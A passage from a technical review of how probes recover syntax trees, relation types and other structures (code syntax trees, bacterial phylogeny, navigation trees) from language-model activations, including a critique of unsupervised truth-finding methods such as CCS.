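In an exact squared-distance embedding, each edge has a direction of its own, and nothing links the direction to the type of relation. Real embeddings turn out to be more regular. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, fitted structural probes to multilingual BERT in 11 languages and then looked at the vector that runs from each dependent to its head after the linear map:

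*v* = *B*(*h*_head − *h*_dependent)

The probe is trained to make the length of this vector close to 1, but it isn't told the type of relation. Chi and colleagues plotted 100,000 such vectors in two dimensions and coloured each by its Universal Dependencies relation type. The types largely formed separate clusters, and a cluster usually contained the same relation from several languages.

Languages can share clusters only if the subspace that the probe finds transfers between them. A probe trained and tested on the same language beat the better of two baselines, a chain and an untrained multilingual BERT, by an average of 22.0 points of UUAS. A probe trained on the ten other languages beat it by an average of 15.5 points. The gain from training on the other languages was smallest for Chinese, at 7.1 points. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put adjectives before the noun recovered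 edges to French adjectives about as well when the adjective came after the noun (86%) as when it came before (84%).

The clusters departed from Universal Dependencies in several ways:

- Adjectives before the noun and adjectives after it formed separate groups.
- Articles, possessives and demonstratives, which all count as determiners, split up. Definite articles at the start of a sentence formed yet another group.
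- Words like "not" had a cluster to themselves, apart from other adverbs.
- Indirect objects fell in with direct objects.
- Phrases such as "in the morning" mostly joined the subjects when they came early in the sentence and the objects when they came later.

Chi and colleagues argue that the probe can't have memorised these groups, since nobody trained it on relation types. This is an advantage over a probe trained on labels. But the groups may not be grammatical relations in the full sense, because word class and position could produce much of the pattern. Subtracting a noun's activation from an article's will give similar results for different pairs if articles have similar activations to begin with. The separation of subjects from objects is better evidence, since both link a noun to a verb, but the behaviour of phrases like "in the morning" suggests that position contributes there too.

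The evidence is also visual, coming from drawings made with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together but can distort the overall arrangement. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this and show drawings made with several settings. They saw no significant trend when they instead used principal component analysis, which projects the points onto the directions of greatest spread. The types may therefore differ along directions that account for little of the total variation. In the untrained model, the clusters followed individual words, so "for" and the French "pour" each had their own cluster, and relations from different languages hardly overlapped.

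A space fitted only to distances does contain some information about relation types. But it contains too little to label a tree, judging by the structural probe's score of 74% on Diego-Simón and colleagues' test of parallel edges.

### The Polar Probe

Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore train the directions as well. Their Polar Probe, named after polar coordinates, uses distance to represent whether an edge exists and direction to represent its type. They motivate it with "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", which the structural probe's distances don't distinguish.

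Like the structural probe, the Polar Probe is a single matrix *B*. Its loss has two terms. The structural term, *L*_S, is the average absolute error of the squared distances, as in the structural probe.

The angular term uses only true edges. Write each edge as a vector *s*, the activation of the head minus that of the dependent. The term compares edges two at a time:

*L*_A = mean of (cos(*Bs*, *Bs*′) − *δ*)²

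Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two mapped edges, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The target *δ* is 1 if both edges have the same type and 0 otherwise. Training minimises *L*_S + 10*L*_A.

After training, Diego-Simón and colleagues add up the mapped edges of each type in the training data to get one prototype vector per type. Decoding a new sentence takes three steps:

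1. Find the edges from the squared distances, with a minimum spanning tree.
2. For each edge between words *i* and *j*, compute the cosine between *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ) and every prototype. The type is the one whose cosine is largest in absolute value.
3. If that cosine is positive, *i* is the head. If it is negative, *j* is.

If the vector from "dog" to "chased" has a cosine of 0.8 with the prototype for subjects and 0.2 with the one for objects, the edge is a subject relation with "chased" as its head. Subtracting in the other order gives −0.8 and −0.2 and leads to the same answer. The method doesn't require depths, but because it handles each edge separately, it can give a word two heads.

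Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the larger BERT, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on sentences from the English Web Treebank. They measured the labelled attachment score (LAS), the share of words with both the right head and the right type of relation. All three models did best at layer 16, where BERT scored 70.2, Llama 62.9 and Mistral 60.6. Scores peaked at about 128 dimensions, similar to the structural probe.

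In Llama, the Polar Probe's LAS was about 90% higher than the structural probe's across layers, but this comparison is uneven because the structural probe wasn't trained to represent types or directions. The two probes had about the same UUAS, which is more informative because it shows that adding the angular term did no visible harm to the edges. This is a little surprising, since parallel edges conflict with an exact squared-distance embedding. Evidently the compromise changes few of the comparisons that determine the spanning tree. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* also found that the Polar Probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe as the subject and verb moved apart, and suggests that the extra constraint makes it rely less on words being neighbours.

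Diego-Simón and colleagues also wrote 100 sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", along with shorter versions. When they plotted the mapped words, the main clause ("The book fascinates my teacher") had nearly the same layout whether or not another clause interrupted it. This supports the idea that the same set of directions works at every level of the tree.

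They conclude that a subspace of the activations fully represents syntactic trees in this way. A LAS of 60 to 70 is too low to support "fully". *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025) lists scores of about 87 to 92 for trained parsers on two releases of the same treebank. Those parsers have far more adjustable parameters, so part of the gap reflects the limits of a linear map, but distance and direction may also miss some of the syntax.

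The angular result also has a less abstract reading. Apart from the lengths of the vectors, the cosine between an edge and a prototype *V* is

*V*·*Bh*ᵢ − *V*·*Bh*ⱼ

which is one linear feature read at both words and then subtracted. A feature that is high for nouns and low for articles would be enough to recognise most article edges, whatever the model represents about the link between the two words. Diego-Simón and colleagues themselves suggest that similar activations for words of the same class explain why raw activations, with no probe at all, scored 80% on the test of parallel edges. A Polar Probe trained on a randomly initialised model scored 50%, so the probe needs trained activations to work. That control doesn't separate word class from syntax, however. A harder one would keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the layers above them, as Chi and colleagues did for their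 untrained baseline.

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs (2026)* has since applied the same method to relations of meaning.

### DepProbe

Every word except the root has exactly one head, so one can treat the type of the edge to its head as a property of the word itself and read it from a single activation, rather than as a direction between two words. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, built DepProbe on this idea, using two matrices. One gives distances between words, as in the structural probe. The other, *L*, gives each word a score for each of the 37 relation types in Universal Dependencies, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

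DepProbe doesn't need depths, because "root" is one of its 37 types. It starts the tree with the word most likely to be the root. It then repeatedly adds the remaining word closest to the tree, makes it a dependent of the tree word it is closest to, and gives it its most probable type other than "root". This is Prim's algorithm started at the predicted root, so the result is always a proper tree. The run shown earlier began at "chased", so each word depends on the word it joined. For example, "cat" depends on "chased", and "a" depends on "cat".

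Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested DepProbe on multilingual BERT in 13 languages. They took distances from layer 6 and relation types from layer 7, the layers that had worked best on English. For comparison, they reimplemented the method that attaches each word using distances and depths, which they call DirProbe. They also trained a full parser that adjusts BERT's weights as well.

| Method | Model | Languages | Trained parameters | Right head | Right head and type (LAS) |
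|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirProbe | Multilingual BERT | 13 | 197,000 | about 70 | no types |
| DepProbe | Multilingual BERT | 13 | 127,000 | 67 | 60 |
| Full parser | Multilingual BERT | 13 | 183 million | 91 | 88 |
| Polar Probe | Larger BERT | English | one matrix | not reported | 70.2 |
| Polar Probe | Llama 2 7B | English | one matrix | not reported | 62.9 |

The Polar Probe's scores are not directly comparable with DepProbe's, since the languages and models differ and DepProbe's scores include punctuation.

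DirProbe's lead of three points more likely comes from the information it uses than from its decoding algorithm. It uses a depth for every word, whereas DepProbe gets all its directions from one guess at the root. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute the lead to DirProbe's more complex decoding algorithm, but that algorithm reduces to choosing the nearest shallower word. DepProbe identified the root 14 percentage points less often than the full parser did. For verbs, it confused the root with the verb of a subordinate or loosely attached clause about twice as often as the parser did.

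DepProbe was meant to help choose which language to train a parser on when the target language has no treebank. Training a full parser takes hours for each candidate, while DepProbe trains in minutes. Its LAS correlated at 0.97 with the full parser's across pairs of languages, and for this use it doesn't matter much why the scores agree. Given two candidate treebanks, choosing the one with the higher DepProbe score would give the better one about 94% of the time.

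DepProbe supports a weaker claim about the model's representation than the Polar Probe does. It shows that a word's activation predicts its relation to its head, which for "the" requires little more than recognising the word. The label also doesn't depend on the predicted head, so an edge to the wrong noun can still have the right label. The Polar Probe's claim is easier to disprove because it requires one geometry to represent both edges and types.

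### What the scores measure

These studies report several scores, which count different things and can disagree.

| Score | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| UUAS | Share of gold edges in the rebuilt tree | Direction, type, distances between unlinked words |
| Unlabelled attachment score (UAS) | Share of words with the right head | Type, distances between unlinked words |
| LAS | Share of words with the right head and type | Distances between unlinked words |
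| Type accuracy | Share of edges or words with the right relation type | Whether the probe can find the edges |
| Root accuracy | Share of sentences with the right root | Everything below the root |
| Distance correlation | How well the predicted distances from each word rank the other words | Whether the edges are right, the size of the distances |

Hewitt and Manning compute the distance correlation by correlating the ranks of each word's predicted distances with the ranks of its true distances, then averaging the results. The running example shows how much this correlation can differ from UUAS. The last row below gives every true edge a distance of 1 and every other pair a distance of 2, so it contains all the edges but no information about how far apart unlinked words are.

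| Distances for the example sentence | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original invented table | 100 | 0.92 |
| "Yesterday" too close to "cat" | 80 | 0.89 |
| 1 for every edge, 2 for every other pair | 100 | 0.84 |

The table with a wrong edge has a higher correlation than the table with every edge right. So a correlation of about 0.85, which is typical for BERT, is compatible with very different trees. Chi and colleagues report both scores, because UUAS can be perfect even when the distances between unlinked words are wrong. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, because parsing researchers have used it for longer and understand it better. The choice of score, like the choice of training objective, depends on whether one wants the trees themselves or a test of the whole geometry.

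The averaging method also affects the score. Vigneaux and colleagues count edges over a whole section of the corpus, which gives long sentences more weight, whereas Diego-Simón and colleagues define LAS sentence by sentence. A probe that gets all 5 edges right in a short sentence and 15 of 25 in a long one scores 67 over all 30 edges, but 80 when the two sentence scores are averaged.

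## Searching without labelled trees

All the probes so far were trained on gold trees, but many languages have no treebank, and a model may organise sentences differently from any published scheme. Hänni writes that an unsupervised method that reliably recovered linguists' trees would be a big win for linguistics. Without labels, a researcher can specify how the intermediate quantities must relate to one another and search the activations for quantities that fit. These searches find such quantities, but often not the intended ones.

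### From relations to a loss

Hänni's post, which reports no experiments of its own, describes the search in steps.

1. Write down relations that the concept satisfies. Most are equations between its values on a small group of inputs. For truth, the values of "Dolphins are birds" and "Dolphins are not birds" should add up to 1.
2. Turn each relation into a loss term. For an equation, move everything to one side and square it. Other properties need terms of their own. To require that a quantity vary between inputs, for example, one can subtract its variance from the loss.
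3. Add up the terms, with a weight for each, and minimise the sum over simple functions of the activations, such as linear features. A penalty on large coefficients favours simpler functions.
4. Ask what else would score as well. If something at least as natural as the target also has a low loss, add a relation that it violates and search again.

For a syntax tree, the relations apply to the intermediate quantities, not to the tree itself.

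Supervised probing is the extreme case, in which every label is its own relation. The structural probe has 15 labels for "The dog chased a cat yesterday", one for each pair of words. Hänni suggests that the number of relations needed to find a concept indicates how natural the concept is for the model. If two or three are enough, the model's own features must have ruled out most of the candidates.

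Step 4 is the hardest. Suppose an investigator wants to find the utility a model assigns to each outcome, meaning how desirable the model rates it. The utility of a gamble should be the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But Hänni points out that the expected value of any other quantity obeys the same rule, so a feature for expected rainfall would fit as well as one for utility.

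### Truth by consistency

The simplest worked example is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues used to look for truth in a language model's activations. CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both, and CCS takes the activation of the last token of each.

Whether a text ends in "Yes" would itself satisfy the relations perfectly. CCS therefore subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then computes a linear feature and squashes it to a value between 0 and 1, which gives *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. The loss for one question is

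(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency term on the left requires the two values to add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy it, so the confidence term on the right requires one of the two values to be close to 0.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
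| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer the question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. With the values 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, so CCS answers that cats are mammals. Swapping the values gives 0.15 and the opposite answer, but the loss is the same. The search can therefore find a direction without determining which end corresponds to "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one, but they also describe a way to choose between them without labels, using statements joined by "and".

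Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one of the two options, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the direct accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA rather than misled it. This makes the result weaker evidence of hidden knowledge.

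In one comparison, they subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation for each question and took the direction along which these differences varied most. This method scored 70.1% without using either term of the loss, which hinted at a problem.

### What else fits

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes/no property of the questions. For example, let *h* be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe returns *h* for the "Yes" text and 1 − *h* for the "No" text, its two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so its loss is 0, the lowest possible.

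The proof shows that such a function exists, but not that a linear probe can compute it or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. In one, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word.

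Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a feature that only detects "Banana" has the same value for both and violates the consistency relation. The probe must respond to a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". The activations must already have contained this combination, because a linear probe can't compute it from separate features for the two words. For the same reason, a linear probe couldn't compute the colour of an Othello disc from "mine" and whose turn it was.

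In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt matched the word Alice had used, rather than tracking her beliefs.

They also tried a subtler version, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give on company texts, but stayed accurate on other topics.

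### Replies and later tests

Farquhar and colleagues doubt Burns's suggestion that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so that one could examine each and pick out the model's own knowledge. They argue that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from features for the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, each of which would be roughly consistent.

Another response is to remove the distractions first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs of activations and subtracts averages within each group instead of over the whole dataset. If the groups separated "Banana" from "Shed", this would remove the combination that misled CCS. The method can't remove a distraction that the grouping misses.

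Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, studied why CCS works when it does. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B with one term of the loss removed. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% with the full loss, 81% without the consistency term, and 60% without the confidence term. So the consistency relation that motivated the method mattered less than the confidence term, which was only meant to rule out a constant output of 0.5. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and truth is often one of these directions in data built from contrasting pairs.

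Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be relative, because every pair is trivially consistent along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. They therefore look for directions along which the sum of the two activations in a pair varies little compared with the activations themselves. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no random starting values. The method's accuracy was similar to CCS's. It also scores each direction, and the scores showed that the datasets on which CCS was unreliable did not isolate a single contrasting feature. The scores make failures easier to diagnose, but the search still needs data in which truth is the main thing that differs.

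*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) accepts the objection to CCS and searches for true/false labels instead of a direction. The labels must be logically consistent, and the model must be able to predict each one from the others. The paper claims that this method can match or exceed human supervision, even for training a general-purpose assistant.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains the hardest tests so far. The tests used Llama 3.1 models and a range of methods, including CCS and a method related to the label search that takes less compute. One dataset contained political statements that varied independently in accuracy and political leaning. Most methods recovered the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which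 nearly all the examples had the same answer, and questions with no objective answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly.

As of early 2026, these methods find a prominent feature that fits the relations, but whether that feature is truth depends on the data. Syntax has the advantage that treebanks exist for some languages, so researchers can search without the trees and then use them to check the result.

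### Same structure, different words

*Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) starts from the assumption that replacing the words of a sentence should not change its structure. In "The dog chased a cat yesterday" and "The boy read a book quietly", "dog" relates syntactically to "cat" as "boy" does to "book", so a representation of syntax should give both pairs similar values.

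To get such sentences without a parser, they took 150,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used BERT to rewrite each one six times. Going from left to right, they hid one content word at a time and replaced it with one of BERT's 30 most likely predictions. They left function words such as "the" unchanged and required each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. The rewritten sentences usually keep the original grammar but mean something quite different.

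They then trained a linear map *f* from activations of 2,048 numbers to vectors of 75, and represented a pair of words by *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*). For a given pair, the loss compares its cosine distance *d*₊ to the matching pair in a rewritten sentence with its distance *d*₋ to a pair from an unrelated one:

exp(*d*₊) / (exp(*d*₊) + exp(*d*₋))

The loss is 0.5 when the matching and unrelated pairs are equally far apart. If the matching pair is 0.2 apart and the unrelated pair 0.9 apart, the loss is 0.33. The unrelated pair is always the closest one in the current batch of 500, to make the task hard.

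Ravfogel and colleagues tested the map on ELMo by finding the nearest neighbour of each word among 400,000 others and checking what the two had in common, using trees from an automatic parser:

| Shared with the nearest neighbour | Before the map | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Type of relation to the head | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| Head's own type of relation | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| Full path to the top of the phrase-structure tree | 16.6% | 25.3% |
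| The same word | 73.6% | 28.4% |

The map removes much of the information about which word is which, and makes grammatical role more prominent. However, the matching words also always have the same position in their sentences, the same word class and the same function words around them, so a map that kept only these properties would also do well in training. But the same training on an ELMo with random weights gave 46.1% on the first row of the table, which is worse than using no map. An untrained network still passes on information about nearby words, so those cues alone are probably not enough to explain the trained model's result.

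The resulting space represents syntax but doesn't yet give a tree, because nothing in the training makes distances in the space match steps in a tree. To get trees, Ravfogel and colleagues trained an ordinary parser on the new vectors with only 50 to 500 annotated sentences. It did better than a parser trained on the original activations, especially with the fewest sentences. With 200 or more sentences, a parser that learned its own reduction to a smaller space found heads equally well but was still worse at labelling relations. The unlabelled search therefore replaces only some of the annotation.

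### Masking one word to see its effect on another

*Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that requires no further training. BERT learned to fill in blanks, so it computes a vector for a hidden word. To measure how much "chased" matters to "cat", the method first hides "cat" and records the vector in its place. It then hides "chased" as well and records the vector for "cat" again. The distance between the two vectors is the impact of "chased" on "cat".

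Doing this for every pair gives a table of impacts. The six-word example takes 21 runs of BERT, 6 with one word hidden and 15 with two. Unlike tree distances, impacts depend on direction, since "chased" may have a larger impact on "cat" than "cat" has on "chased". A larger impact also suggests a closer link, whereas a larger tree distance means a more remote one, so the reconstruction rule picks the tree with the greatest total impact. The best results came from Eisner's algorithm, which considers only projective trees.

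Wu and colleagues tested the method on short newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank and on 1,000 longer sentences from PUD, a Universal Dependencies treebank. All methods received the correct root.

| Method | Right head, short sentences | Right head, PUD | UUAS, PUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking | 58.6 | 41.7 | 52.1 |
| Every word depends on the next | 49.5 | 35.0 | 39.9 |
| Perturbed masking, untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 | not reported |

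BERT's training clearly matters, but the trees are not much better than chains. With an algorithm that allows non-projective trees, the share of correct heads on PUD fell to 33.2%, lower than the chain's. The trees' lead over chains is larger when edge direction is ignored, partly because the method's heads often differ from the treebank's. In "on Sunday", for example, the method made "on" the head, as some linguists would.

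Supervised structural probes reach a UUAS of about 80 on a BERT model of the same size, though on a different treebank. The paper's reviewers also pointed out the weak scores. Wu and colleagues replied that their result is a lower bound, and that the trees show BERT's "natural" syntax, which need not match any human scheme.

They supported this by giving the trees to a program that judges opinions in reviews, such as whether a reviewer liked a restaurant's salads. On restaurant reviews, it was right 81.2% of the time with BERT's trees and 81.0% with trees from a standard parser. But it also reached 80.8% with simple chains and 81.1% with word positions alone, so this task hardly depends on good trees. On laptop reviews the chains did worse, at 74.4%, against 76.0% for BERT's trees and 76.1% for the parser's.

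The lower-bound argument is sound, but "natural syntax" is a stronger claim than the method supports. Hiding a word removes its meaning as well as its grammatical role. "Dog" probably makes "cat" easier to guess whether or not the two are linked in the tree, so the impacts reflect both meaning and grammatical role.

### Relations that hold for every tree

Neither of these searches uses the fact that the target is a tree. Ravfogel and colleagues compare pairs across sentences, and Wu and colleagues rely on the algorithm to produce a tree from any table of impacts. But distances in a tree satisfy a strong constraint called the four-point condition. Any four words can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within each pair. In a tree, the two largest of these three sums are always equal.

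For "The", "dog", "a" and "cat" in the running example, the sums are:

- The–dog and a–cat: 1 + 1 = 2
- The–a and dog–cat: 4 + 2 = 6
- The–cat and dog–a: 3 + 3 = 6

This is because "The" and "dog" are at one end of this part of the tree and "a" and "cat" are at the other. The paths in each of the last two sums cross the middle twice in total, while those in the first sum never cross it.

The loss term for four words is the squared difference between the two largest sums, so computing it requires no labels. For the invented measurements used earlier to rebuild the tree, the sums are 1.5, 4.8 and 5.3, so the loss is (5.3 − 4.8)² = 0.25.

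The condition alone guarantees only that the distances fit some tree, which may have edges of any length and extra nodes that are not words. To rule these out, all distances must also be whole numbers, the distances among any three words must add up to an even number, and the pairs of words at distance 1 must connect the whole sentence. Any table that meets the condition and these requirements comes from a tree whose nodes are exactly the words.

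But it could be any of the 1,296 trees for six words. The most worrying tree is the chain that links each word to the next. Its distances are the linear distances between words, which satisfy all of these relations. For the same four words, the sums are again 2, 6 and 6. Since models also represent word position, a search based on these relations alone could easily find word order and miss the syntax.

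Hänni describes the general problem as choosing how many relations to use in the search. With too few, something other than the target fits at least as well, but with too many, the search may look for structure that the model doesn't have.

One could exclude the chain by adding a relation that requires distances between words to stay the same when a word moves without changing the tree. "Yesterday the dog chased a cat" has the same tree as the original sentence, but "yesterday" is five places from "cat" instead of one, so distances based on word order would violate the relation. The relation also assumes that the model treats an adverb the same way at both ends of a sentence, but the clusters that Chi and colleagues found in multilingual BERT give reason to doubt this.

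## Applying the procedure to other structures

Other things besides sentences have a structure too complex for a single number to represent. Researchers have tried similar probes on program code, the family tree of bacteria, trees and relations described in a prompt, and simple scenes. Some studies needed only new data, but in others tree distance was not enough. All five of the main studies measured intermediate quantities, but only two then rebuilt the structure and scored the result.

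### Syntax trees of program code

Software that processes code usually begins by building an abstract syntax tree. Its leaves are the tokens of the code, and its inner nodes stand for constructs such as an assignment or a block of statements. An inner node has no token of its own, so the model computes no activation for it, and a probe can't measure its distance to other nodes.

Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, solved this by giving each gap between neighbouring tokens a height and a label. Both come from the lowest node that lies above the two tokens. The lines `selected = element` and `break` have four tokens and therefore three gaps:

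| Gap between | Height | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `selected` and `=` | 2 | expression statement + assignment |
| `=` and `element` | 1 | none |
| `element` and `break` | 3 | block |

A separate list gives a label to any token that has an inner node to itself, which here is "break statement" for `break`.

The heights work like the split scores for phrase-structure trees. The rule cuts at the greatest height first, which separates `break` from the rest and puts a "block" node above both parts. The cut at height 2 creates two nodes, an expression statement with an assignment below it. The last cut has no label because it belongs to a dummy node, which the method adds so that every node has exactly two branches. Removing the dummy node correctly leaves `selected`, `=` and `element` side by side under the assignment.

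The probe maps each activation to 128 dimensions. The squared distance between two neighbouring tokens gives the height of the gap. To find the gap's label, the probe compares the difference between the two mapped vectors with one learned vector per label. Only the order of the heights matters for the tree, so training looks at two gaps at a time. If gap *i* should be higher than gap *j*, the loss is

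max(0, 1 − (*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ))

where *d* is the predicted height. The loss is zero once *d*ᵢ exceeds *d*ⱼ by at least 1.

Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 pieces of code in each of three languages. They scored the rebuilt trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe recovered. A node counts as correct if it has the right label and covers the right stretch of code.

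| Model | Trained on | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's word vectors without context | code | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | only the word vectors | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | English text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERTa | code | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| CodeT5 | code | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT | code | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | code | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

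All the trained models score far above the two baselines. Surprisingly, RoBERTa, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, does about as well as two of the models trained on code, so much of what the probe recovers doesn't depend on having learned a programming language. GraphCodeBERT's lead of six or seven points over RoBERTa is better evidence of such learning than its lead over the baselines.

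The paper describes its method as recovering whole syntax trees. The trees are complete and labelled, but about a quarter of their nodes are wrong, and the paper doesn't analyse which kinds. An ordinary parser makes no such errors on valid code, and the study used one to produce its gold trees. The probe also measures distances only between neighbouring tokens, so it doesn't test whether the geometry fits the tree for tokens further apart.

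F1 again peaked between 64 and 128 dimensions, but it then fell instead of levelling off as it does for sentences. It fell because the probe's map can drop directions but can't stretch or shrink the ones it keeps. With all 768 dimensions, the map can only rotate the activations, which leaves the distances between them unchanged, so those distances also reflect everything else the activations contain.

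### The family tree of bacteria

The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a language model for DNA, on genomes from all domains of life. Identifying which species a stretch of DNA comes from would help the model predict the rest, so it may represent how species are related. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) tests this on more than 2,400 species of bacteria.

The intermediate quantity is again distance in a tree, but the branches have different lengths. Each length reflects the number of mutations in 120 genes that biologists use to compare bacteria, and the distance between two species is the total length of the branches that connect them.

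Goodfire had to construct an activation for each species, because a species is not a single token. They took random stretches of 4,000 DNA letters covering about 5% of each genome, ran them through the model and averaged the activations over the second half of every stretch. Using the same gene from each species would not have shown whether the model represents ancestry, because related species have nearly identical versions of the gene, and similar inputs produce similar activations either way.

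Goodfire first measured distances between species without training a probe. They linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and added up the angles along the shortest chain of links between each pair. These distances rose in line with evolutionary distances, except for the very largest, which nearly all involved one unusual order of bacteria, the Mycoplasmatales.

Goodfire then trained a linear map to ten dimensions in which the cosine between two species' vectors tracks their evolutionary distance. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so this is close to a structural probe on normalised vectors. The predicted distances correlated with the true ones at 0.98, and at about 0.9 for groups of related species left out of training.

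Goodfire did not rebuild the tree, and a minimum spanning tree would have been the wrong way to do it. The living species are the tree's leaves, and the inner nodes are extinct ancestors with no genome to run through the model. A spanning tree would join living species directly to one another, as if one descended from the other. Biologists use methods such as neighbour joining, which add the missing ancestors when building a tree from a table of distances.

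A correlation of 0.98 doesn't guarantee that such a tree would be right. Among three close relatives, the branching depends on which two are closest, and the small differences in distance that decide this hardly affect a correlation over nearly three million pairs. Ten dimensions are also too few for an exact fit. Every species sits at the end of its own branch, and a squared-distance embedding needs a separate direction for each branch, so 2,400 species would need roughly 2,400 dimensions. The probe has probably captured the broad divisions of the tree, but its accuracy on the fine branching is unknown.

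The model may also be representing something simpler than ancestry. Genomes differ in how often particular short combinations of letters appear, and related species tend to have similar frequencies. Goodfire could predict a species' position in the ten dimensions from the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters, with a correlation of about 0.9. If the model is representing these frequencies, the probe would place two distantly related species close together when their frequencies are similar. Rebuilding the tree and checking where such species end up would be a good test.

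### Trees that a model has to navigate

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, looked for trees in a model's reasoning. Their prompts show a small tree with randomly numbered nodes and ask for the shortest path between two of them. The following tree is typical:

```
5
├── 0
│   ├── 6
│   └── 2
└── 3
    ├── 4
    └── 1
```

The path from 6 to 4 is "6 0 5 3 4". Half of the 1,000 tasks include a stop on the way. Going from 6 to 4 by way of 2 gives "6 0 2 0 5 3 4", which passes through node 0 twice.

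Dawes and colleagues tested three Qwen models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, and three older Qwen chat models. They applied the probes to the activations of the node numbers in the final answer. To limit overfitting, they first reduced these activations to their top ten principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. These components account for about 90% of the variance in most layers.

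The distance probe maps the ten components to between two and five dimensions and fits the unsquared distance to the tree distance. The depth probe is a single linear feature. The baseline evaluates the same probes against the true tree with its nodes shuffled.

| Model | Paths entirely correct | Mean squared error of distance | Correlation for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
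| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

In the 14B reasoning model, an error of 0.40 means the predicted distance is typically off by about 0.6 steps. Both probes beat the shuffled baseline, and retraining them on five separate parts of the data gave similar subspaces. The depth result is much less convincing than the distance result, since a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation.

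Dawes and colleagues applied the probes to trees with three or four levels below the root, although the training trees had only one or two. The distance probe still worked well in the middle and later layers when the model's answer was correct. The correlation for depth was only 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that distance depends only on how two nodes relate, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root.

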